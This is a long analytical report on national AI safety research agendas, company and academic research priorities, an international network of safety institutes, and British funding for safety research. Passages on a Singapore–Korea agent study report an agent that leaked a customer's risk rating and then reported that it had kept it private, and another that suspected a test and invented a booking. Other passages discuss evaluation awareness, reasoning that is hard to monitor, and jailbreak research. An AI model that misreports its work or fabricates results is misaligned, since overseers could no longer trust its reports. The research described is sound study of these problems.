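| EU | AI Act (2024) and its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Tests for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss-of-control risks |
| Canada | Research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | The industry ministry, with the research organisation CIFAR | Questions chosen by academics; AI-generated content |
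| Japan | AI Basic Plan (2025; revision drafted in 2026) | The cabinet | AI-enabled cyberattacks; detection of AI-generated content |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Methods for evaluating risk; agents that handle sensitive data |
| Singapore | National AI R&D Plan (2026) | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Responsible AI; tests of agents and of many languages |
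| India | IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Ministry of Electronics and IT | Deepfake detection; bias; removing data from trained models |

The EU and Korean documents are laws rather than research roadmaps, but they create a need for research because officials have to enforce them. Under the AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. If the state of the art is poor, a company can obey the law and still learn little about its model. The AI Office has therefore sought contractors to develop tests for the four risks in the table, which are also the ones the code of practice singles out.

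Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has funded different subjects through ELSA, its network on safe AI. ELSA works on robustness guarantees, training models without exposing private data, and human oversight. It began in 2022, before most governments paid much attention to general-purpose AI, and its subjects apply to medical software and self-driving cars as well as chatbots.

Japan's government drafted a revision of its AI plan about six months after adopting the original, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft highlights AI-enabled cyberattacks, supports technology to detect AI-generated content, and calls for closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers. Japan also has strong reasons to want more AI. In its 2025 innovation strategy, the Cabinet Office put AI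 under the heading "Promoting innovation while mitigating risks" and hoped AI would help with an ageing population, emptying rural areas and old infrastructure.

India mainly prioritises tools. Projects under the "safe and trusted AI" part of its mission include detectors for fake voices, a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture, and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. India's safety institute is a network of universities and other partners, so these projects are a better guide to India's priorities than any central agenda.

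### Canada and Singapore choose their questions differently

Canada founded its AI safety institute in November 2024 within its industry ministry, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The institute has two streams of research. The government directs one through the National Research Council. CIFAR runs the other, in which academics propose their own questions and compete for grants.

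The early grants covered subjects including how programmers can stay in control of AI coding assistants, how to make automated chemistry laboratories safe, and whether AI systems can be aligned through debate. CIFAR also set up larger teams to build tools for people outside universities. One team helps courts deal with AI-generated evidence, and another works on models' bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin.

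With this approach, a researcher may notice a problem that no official would have thought to list, but nobody has to make sure that the projects add up to a solution. Britain's alignment team, by contrast, starts from a sketch of a safety argument and looks for people to fill its gaps. In Canada, a gap could remain because no applicant found it interesting. Canada's institute has reduced this risk by also joining the British-led Alignment Project.

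Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, picks practical problems and builds tests for them. One of its main subjects is how well protections work across languages. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply in Malay, and a developer that tests mainly in English would miss this. After a challenge in which people tried to bypass the protections of AI apps, the institute reported that the apps' security behaviour was inconsistent and their multilingual protections were inadequate.

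The institute's other main subject is agents. Its approach is narrower than Canada's and less likely to produce a new theory of alignment, but it produces methods that other governments can repeat, as South Korea's institute did.

### A joint test of agents that handle private data

Suppose an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes it needs also mention that its employer may sue the other company. A good assistant would leave the possible lawsuit out of the summary and remind only colleagues about it.

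*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, used twelve tasks to test whether agents would leak information during routine work, with no attacker involved. Most research on leaks concerns attackers who trick an agent into revealing something.

Each institute designed six tasks and built its own test environment, with tools such as email, calendars and databases. Each institute then ran all twelve tasks ten times on each of three models, two closed and one open-weight, for a total of 720 runs. The study does not name the models, so a company could not use the results to choose a product.

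A fourth model played the user and graded each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Some criteria covered correctness, such as whether the agent invited the right people, and others covered safety, such as whether the email to the other company left out the lawsuit. If an agent never sent the email, the grader marked the safety criterion "not applicable", so that an agent couldn't look safe by failing to do its job.

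The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion that applied.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B (closed) | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C (open-weight) | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

These figures are low because small failure rates add up when a task has many criteria. The agents met between 74% and 94% of the individual criteria for correctness and at least 80% of those for safety.

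An agent could also complete its task correctly and still leak information. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked the agent who the supplier was and what it charged. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe.

In another task, an agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating. It then included the rating in its reply to the customer, and afterwards reported that it had kept the rating private. Someone who read only the reasoning or the final report would have thought the agent followed the rules. Baek and colleagues conclude that graders should judge agents by what they actually sent.

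The two institutes differed most on model B in Singapore's tasks, where its combined score was 58% at one institute and 35% at the other, almost entirely because of correctness. The model was fully safe in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, but it completed the whole task correctly in 35 runs at one institute and 21 at the other. The institutes therefore agreed closely on the model's safety in these tasks, despite the gap in combined scores.

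Their agreement is not fully independent, because both used the same model as grader and could have shared its mistakes. People checked only a 10% sample of the runs. The simulated user also sometimes started behaving like an assistant or invented facts, though giving it more background information mostly stopped it from inventing facts.

The institutes deliberately gave agents access to more data than they needed. Many companies probably do the same, but those that restrict access carefully should see fewer leaks. Evaluation awareness was rare and appeared only in a flight-booking task, where one agent could not open the booking site, decided it was in a test, made up a reservation and started adding it to the calendar.

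### The international network of institutes

The Singaporean and Korean institutes had already worked together in the international network that grew out of the Seoul statement of May 2024. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, that statement left each government largely free to decide what its institute should do. The institutes in the network are very different, but it gives them some common work.

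The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not India. The institutes described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. They agreed to work together on research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. AI-generated content was an early subject for joint research.

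Most of the network's visible output has come from joint tests. Singapore and Japan announced a report in February 2025 on how safe language models are in different languages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. The third exercise moved on to agents, with Singapore leading the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the part on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part. According to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, the organisers wanted to develop a common approach to multilingual safety testing that could work at scale. The Singapore–Korea study followed up a finding from this exercise that agents can struggle with sensitive data even when nobody attacks them.

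In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a refocusing that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described it as part of a wider trend. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

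The new name fits the network's existing work, since the joint tests were about measurement. But it omits part of the founding mission, in which members also promised to suggest ways of reducing harm. A group that defines itself by measurement could easily leave that to others.

The network has since met in Seoul and published a best-practice document on evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The joint tests have so far produced methods and shown how much results depend on details of the setup, but they have not produced a common score that a regulator in one country could accept from another without checking it. The Singapore–Korea study shows why this is difficult. The two institutes agreed on the tasks, models and criteria but still got quite different combined scores for one of the models.

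### What is different for smaller states

A government with a small institute can't test every model for every risk, so it has good reason to concentrate on what others will neglect, and language is the clearest example. American and British testers will probably look for hacking ability whatever Kenya does, but they are much less likely to check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili. In a shared exercise, each country can supply speakers of its languages and use the tests that the others have built.

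The Indian study of agricultural advice and the Canadian work on courts also concern public services, where the people affected may not have chosen to use AI. A farmer who gets biased advice from a government app can't easily switch to a competitor. These studies need local knowledge more than a large computing budget.

Access to frontier models is harder to arrange. Singapore and South Korea tested models through the developers' ordinary online interfaces. That was enough to study leaks in office work, but it would not let an institute examine a model before release or look inside a closed one. Even Britain's early access to American models proved fragile in September 2026. Smaller countries have less to offer developers in return, which helps explain why Japan put cooperation with developers into its draft plan. The EU is an exception because the AI Act gives it legal powers over companies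 that want to sell there.

Sharing tests saves money, but if ten institutes use the same flawed test, all ten may reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement will make it look more convincing. Institutes in Singapore and South Korea each built their own version of a test, which costs more but can expose such flaws. This approach would work even better if each country used a different grading model.

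### Does safety appear in the Kyoto Vision?

In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. Its priorities are very different, as it concerns using AI to do science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the vision's three parts cover new ways to fund and organise research, the use of AI in research, and support for young scientists. Governments pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, data, computing power and experimental facilities.

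AI safety is not one of the three parts, and press accounts of the text mention no pledge on it. The closest commitment is on research integrity, where the signatories promised to uphold reproducibility and transparency and to recognise negative and null results, as EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026) reported. The promise applies to science in general, but it could help safety research, where it is useful to know that a safeguard failed.

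The omission is odd because the Vision also looks forward to large-scale autonomous experiments. An AI system that runs a laboratory needs access to equipment and data, and the Singapore–Korea study found that agents misuse much simpler access. Canada's research on automated chemistry laboratories addresses this problem directly, but Canada did not sign the Vision, and neither did India. Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed, as did Britain and six EU members, including Germany and Italy.

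Signing the Vision does not mean that a government has lost interest in safety. The Vision is a single page and commits signatories to nothing specific, according to Curry (2026), in *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold*. Governments can also promote AI in one document and test it under another. Most of the criticism has concerned academic freedom. Curry points out that the text leans heavily on the White House's July report on American science, which attacks universities' autonomy. *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ* (Rønning, 2026) reports that the president of Norway's national academy of science urged the government to reject the Vision for similar reasons. Norway had not decided by late October, and American officials had told it that it could still join.

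## How do government priorities differ from those of AI companies and academic researchers?

Governments, AI companies and academic researchers name many of the same safety topics but put their effort into different ones. Recent government lists give high priority to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the main AI conferences publish very little on it. Companies have written far more about training models with human feedback than about what happens when many AI systems interact. Since the White House called for breakthroughs in interpretability in July 2025, two leading companies have announced that they are moving away from the most ambitious form of that research.

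### What companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They kept the 80 papers about preventing large-scale misuse or accidents and assigned each to the best-fitting category.

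Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness (making systems behave acceptably in unfamiliar situations or under attack) for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Only one paper was about model organisms (models deliberately built with flaws), and none was about control or multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting with one another).

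Companies keep some safety research private, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each kind of work. The research might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback could bring all three benefits, because it made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people or give illegal advice. They expected slow progress on model organisms, multi-agent safety and systems that are safe by design unless governments, universities or philanthropists supported the work. They did not include control among these areas, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since built monitors for their own models.

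A later study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared companies with universities using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from the same three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. An AI model sorted them by topic, and the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

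Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses of AI products, such as "hospital" and "phishing". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, so both groups neglected these subjects. The difference was much larger for misinformation, with 8 company papers and 53 university papers. No paper in either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

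Published papers may be becoming a worse guide to what companies study. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues think it may have withheld research for competitive reasons. The papers companies do publish are still very influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

Company plans can also be more specific than government lists. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a February 2026 goal to automate the search for jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The automated system had to match the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026. The company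 judged its own success, but it had defined success in advance, which the Singapore list did not do.

### What academics publish

In *Whose Safety?*, the largest count of conference research, Silva (2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered AI ethics papers for the first time in the period.

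Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35% were about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% about alignment training. Control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%.

This count probably understates the work on those four subjects. Silva gave each paper one main topic from its title and abstract, so an interpretability paper about detecting lies might count only as interpretability. The count also leaves out the many tests of dangerous capabilities that safety institutes and companies publish in their own reports. Some of the conference papers have company authors, so they are only an approximate measure of academic work.

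Academic publications don't match what safety researchers say is important. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, tests for weapons knowledge and tests for hacking ability both ranked among the five most promising topics, but Silva found only eleven conference papers in six years that were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities of any kind.

### Ten topics compared

In the table, a topic is a *priority* if a document gives it a heading or lists it as a goal or main research direction. A topic is *mentioned* if it comes up only under another subject, and *absent* if it does not appear in the headings, summaries or lists of priorities. For published papers, a topic is a priority if at least 5% of the safety papers are about it, and a smaller share counts as a mention.

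The company column combines Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It starts from the count by Delaney and colleagues and adds topics that at least one of the three has since taken up. The last column uses Silva's count, because papers show what researchers chose to work on as well as what they recommended. The table excludes the *International AI Safety Report*, which does not set priorities, and China's frameworks, which mostly give instructions to developers. Several codes are matters of judgement.

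| Topic | Singapore list (2026) | UK institute | US Action Plan (2025) | Three companies | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation science | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Interpretability | Mentioned | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) | Priority | Priority | Absent | Priority | Priority |
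| Theory of alignment | Mentioned | Priority | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Control and monitoring | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Mentioned |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Mentioned |
| Open-weight safeguards | Priority | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Not counted separately |
| Effects on society | Priority | Priority | Mentioned | Mentioned | Priority, but as AI ethics |
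| Multi-agent risk | Priority | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Evaluation science is the only topic prioritised in every column. Agreement on other topics can be misleading because the same label may cover quite different research. Under scalable oversight, for example, the British institute wants proofs about debate between AI systems, while many of the company papers on human feedback covered methods that already worked on chatbots. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep favouring these methods because they bring benefits sooner.

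### Why the priorities differ

In the three government documents, research priorities depend more on what each government has asked its officials to achieve than on the general role of a public funder. Public funders are supposed to pay for useful work that companies neglect, such as the theory of alignment, which has little immediate commercial use and accounts for less than 2% of conference safety papers. Only the British institute emphasises it. The institute's mandate lets it pay mathematicians for years of work that may come to nothing, whereas the American plan justifies research mainly by its value for defence and competition.

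**Access to models** explains the row on control fairly well. It is easier to test whether a monitor would catch an AI agent sabotaging a company's research with access to the company's software, records and most capable agents. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have exclusive access to user logs, reports of safety incidents and the data used to adjust their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These figures would help outsiders choose research problems but wouldn't let them run experiments on the companies' systems.

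Only 20 of the conference papers are mainly about control or monitoring, which fits this explanation. But access does not explain the neglect of multi-agent risk, on which Silva found only 19 papers. Academics can connect several agents through the developers' ordinary online services, much as the Singaporean and Korean institutes used those services in their joint test of single agents.

Misuse is a priority in all three government documents, but conferences published just one paper that was mainly about biological risk. This may reflect secrecy as well as neglect, because research on weapons can be too sensitive to publish, as with the British institute's work on dual-use science. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for gaps in misuse research as a whole, because researchers are generally willing to publish attacks. They published 422 papers on red-teaming, many of which presumably describe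 ways to break a model's protections.

The clearest evidence that **political acceptability** shapes government priorities is in the row on society. American officials gave bias and misinformation less attention after a change of president, while academics kept publishing on bias. The timing fits a political explanation much better than a scientific one. Politics may also explain the row on open-weight models, because an administration that encourages companies to release such models has less reason to emphasise their dangers. China is a partial counterexample, because it has also supported open models but its safety framework discusses their risks.

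Academic safety researchers also pay little attention to some social harms, even without government direction. Only 11% of Silva's safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Silva argues that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves those communities out. Silva acknowledges that part of the difference comes from the definitions, which put most research on bias under ethics. But among 254 papers about race, whatever their category, Silva found only three that described the harm as a safety problem. A funding call for "AI safety" could therefore miss researchers who study serious harms under another name.

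Commercial incentives explain why companies wrote so much about human feedback and so little about the harm their products might do. A company that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Multi-agent safety research is also a poor investment for one company if the danger comes partly from other companies' agents.

Profit explains companies' interpretability research less well. Its commercial benefits were indirect, yet it was the second-largest category of company papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of those papers. Work on AI welfare is even harder to explain by profit. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 publication on the subject, while Silva found one conference paper and the government documents do not list the topic. A simple explanation for this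 lack of attention is that few people yet regard AI welfare as an established field. Officials might also find the topic embarrassing, but that would not explain why academics, who don't have to answer to voters, have barely studied it either.

### How companies changed course on interpretability

Government priorities can lag behind research, as they did with interpretability. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. The White House called for interpretability breakthroughs three months later.

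Google DeepMind changed direction first. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, reported that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, which means working out a model's mechanisms piece by piece. The team would instead choose practical safety problems where its skills gave it an advantage, and measure progress with experiments. Before this change, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the company's researchers had published negative findings about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate concepts, and had given work on them lower priority.

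Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts work together. During 2026 it turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text had been more successful.

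*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one such tool. It uses one model trained to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another trained to reconstruct the activity from the description. A close reconstruction means that the description preserved much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training did not directly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

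The new direction still serves a government priority, because evaluation awareness is one of the main problems on the Singapore list. The direction has also become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its text-translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

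The 2026 Singapore list was already more cautious about interpretability by July. The Action Plan was written before either company announced its change, and no later research plan appears to have revised it. An American funder who followed the Action Plan literally might therefore pay for interpretability work that the companies with the most experience in it have scaled back.

Funding long-term interpretability research would not necessarily be a mistake for a government, which can wait longer for results than companies that want them within months. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability suited universities because it does not require the largest models and produces publishable papers. Many researchers still work on it. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page from the 2025 review, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, compared with 9 on extracting a model's hidden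 knowledge and 11 on detecting lies. But two leading teams have found it harder than they hoped to explain models completely. A public funder could reasonably keep supporting the long-term work while asking applicants to show how they would tell, within a year or two, whether their method helps with a real safety problem.

### Do the same people write all the lists?

The differences in the table may be less important than they look, because there is fairly strong evidence that the sources behind it are not independent. The first Singapore list, by Tegmark and colleagues, drew partly on agendas from the three companies and from academics. The Alignment Project, the British-led research fund, is backed partly by Anthropic and Amazon Web Services and refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Silva's categories of safety research also come partly from an Anthropic agenda.

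Researchers also move between these organisations, so an academic who contributes to a government-backed list can be helping to set a company's direction within a year. Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni both contributed to the first Singapore list in April 2025 while at MIT. By December, Engels was helping to write Google DeepMind's new plan for interpretability, and in May 2026 Kantamneni was one of the lead authors of Anthropic's text-translation method.

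Academics and company researchers write surprisingly few papers together, according to Strauss and colleagues. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI research generally. Academic and industry authors work together much less than they would if researchers chose co-authors at random, and joint papers have increased only about as fast as papers overall. Co-authorship is a useful measure because, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues, it reflects full engagement with another researcher's agenda, but it misses informal contact, such as advice and conversations at conferences.

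Many safety papers also come from outside the groups that write the priority lists. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* examined about 2,300 safety papers from three large machine learning conferences and found a verified connection to a known safety organisation or funder in only about 600. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 papers but led only 42, which suggests that company staff often contribute to research that others direct.

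Shared authorship does not seem to make the lists match either. Company staff helped write the Singapore list, but it differs from the company column on five of the ten topics in the table. The US Action Plan, which the White House published as its own policy, differs on four. This gap means little, since coding one topic differently could remove it. But if authorship determined priorities, the Singapore list should have been clearly closer to the companies' priorities than the US plan was.

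The overlap probably does more to explain why the lists share so many topics than why they emphasise each topic as they do. An organisation can take a company's money and still choose different priorities. The Alignment Project, which Anthropic helped fund, deliberately chose areas it considered underrated.

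## How much public money goes to this research?

Britain planned to spend £66 million on its AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026 it promised the institute another £120 million. The institute and its partners have also put about £27 million into research grants through the Alignment Project. Governments spend much more on AI in general. The United States, for example, pledged $5 billion in July 2026 for using AI in science.

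Figures like these are easy to misread because ministers announce funds before any grants are awarded, and most of a grant is still unspent when a researcher wins it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, one of the institute's schemes normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A two-year project would therefore still be receiving money two years after it began.

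An institute's running costs cover testing and advice to ministers as well as research, and a programme to spread the use of AI may include no safety research, so the table lists these kinds of spending separately. Most of its entries are British, so they do not add up to a world total.

| Programme | Amount | Whose money | What it pays for | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66m | UK government | The institute's operations | Planned |
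| AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | UK government | The institute's operations | Planned |
| Extra money for the institute, October 2026 | £120m | UK government | Testing, research and technical standards | Announced |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27m | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Research grants | Awarded |
| Systemic safety grants, from October 2024 | £8.5m, with £4m in the first phase | UK government | Research grants | 20 grants awarded |
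| Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5m | UK government | Research grants | Announced |
| AI in science, July 2026 | $5bn | US federal agencies | Scientific research that uses AI | Pledged |
| AI Safety Fund, one group of grants | Over $5m | Fund announced by an industry group | Research grants | Awarded |

### What Britain's institute costs

DSIT (2025) planned a budget of £240 million for the institute over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations". In cash terms, the annual budget would fall by 9% from 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27, then stay at that level. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27.

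The same table shows planned budgets rising for other research bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, was due to rise from £8.8 billion to almost £10 billion a year. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk projects, was due to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million. Until October 2026, the government was planning to expand public research without expanding its AI safety institute. The National Measurement System, which maintains standards for measurements such as weight and time, was due to get more than twice as much as the institute.

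DSIT warned that its spending might not match these plans. It kept the option of moving money between years and taking it from programmes that underspend, such as funding calls that attract few applicants.

According to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the institute had grown to just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. A budget of £66 million works out at up to £660,000 per technical employee, far more than a salary, so much of it presumably goes on computing power, other staff and work by outsiders.

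In July 2026, the government moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and UKRI to a new business and science department, Computer Weekly reported. This will make the institute's spending harder to follow, because comparing the 2025 plan with later spending will mean checking two departments' accounts.

### How much of the October package is for safety?

The £120 million was part of a much larger AI package. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government called it an additional investment in the institute's testing and research, including work on technical standards. It would raise the planned budget from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, or triple one year's budget if spent in a single year.

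The headline totals for the package are less useful. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million on 24 October. Four days later, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put it at more than £700 million. By then the package included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for the cyber security of hospitals, schools and other public services.

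The items in the Reuters list total £621 million, of which the institute's share is 19%. The rest includes items that few people would call safety research, such as a chip design academy, a fund that invests in British AI companies, and a prize for using AI to solve public policy problems.

Whether other items count depends on the definition. The largest is £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A definition limited to research on AI systems would exclude the laboratory, because it will use AI rather than study it. But the laboratory could count as societal resilience, because early detection would limit the harm if a criminal used a chatbot to help make a dangerous virus. The same argument applies to the £130 million for new cyber defences.

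The total therefore varies about fourfold:

| What counts as safety | Total |
|---|---|
| The institute only | £120m |
| Also the unit for rogue agents | £160m |
| Also biosecurity and cyber defence | £479m |

Only the first of these totals is mainly for studying AI models, and even that includes some money for work other than research. All the totals are correct, so a minister could accurately quote the largest and a critic the smallest.

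OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. This is twice the public money for the laboratory, but the laboratory cannot spend credits on staff or equipment. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the price customers pay normally includes more than the cost of running the model. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to add the £200 million to the government's spending.

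### Who paid for the Alignment Project, and who won?

The Alignment Project is the best documented grant programme in this field. It began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, though it is unclear whether the £15 million included these.

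By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and 59% of those won a grant, so the overall success rate was no more than 7.5%.

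If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, or about £370,000 in cash if £5 million of the total was computing credits. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so many winners will have received much less than the average.

It also appears that the project could have spent more. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the average grant would have cost about £18 million, less than a third of the institute's planned budget for a year. This assumes that they were for similar amounts, and a larger fund would not have helped any that the institute rejected on quality.

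The £27 million includes private money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of what the new partners added. The remaining £21.4 million includes contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, so governments gave less than that. The announcements also list the Canadian and Australian safety institutes as partners, but give no separate amount for either. Canadian officials might reasonably count Canada's contribution as Canadian spending while British officials count the same money as part of a British-led fund, so adding the two countries' totals could count it twice.

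Companies that contribute to a public fund might steer research away from questions that could embarrass them. The selection process offers some protection against this. The institute assessed the initial applications itself, then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It did not say that funders had a vote, but companies could still influence the programme by deciding whether to give again.

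Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, was one of the winners. According to the institute, the board has no part in choosing winners, so this is not evidence of favouritism.

### A second round that did not open

When the first winners were announced, DSIT said a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, The Alignment Project had closed to applications, and its organisers thought they were unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

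The change may have happened because the £12 million from new partners went into a bigger first round, leaving nothing for the second. In February, DSIT described the £27 million as "available", which suggested that some might be left for later, but the project's website later described more than £27 million as awarded in the first round. The October budget could pay for another round, but HM Treasury's summary of the £120 million does not mention grants.

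A gap between funding rounds does more harm than its length suggests. The project set out to attract mathematicians, economists and others who had never worked on alignment. A professor who missed the September 2025 deadline could not know when the next round would open, so would have had good reason to apply for something else. A smaller fund that opened on the same date every year might bring more people into the field than a large one that opened once.

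### The smaller British schemes

The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme was for systemic safety, which means protecting the parts of society that are starting to rely on AI, such as hospitals and banks. It opened in October 2024 with £4 million for about 20 projects, and the government had earmarked £8.5 million for the whole scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute later chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the first phase cost no more than its £4 million budget.

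The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with a budget of £5 million according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Applications closed on 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025), two days after the Alignment Project opened with grants up to five times as large.

Announced funding for the three schemes totals £40.5 million. The awards that can be counted come to about £31 million, with £27 million from the Alignment Project and up to £4 million for systemic safety. The amount that has reached researchers will be lower still until their projects finish. The £40.5 million was announced over about sixteen months, so comparing it with one year of another country's spending would be misleading.

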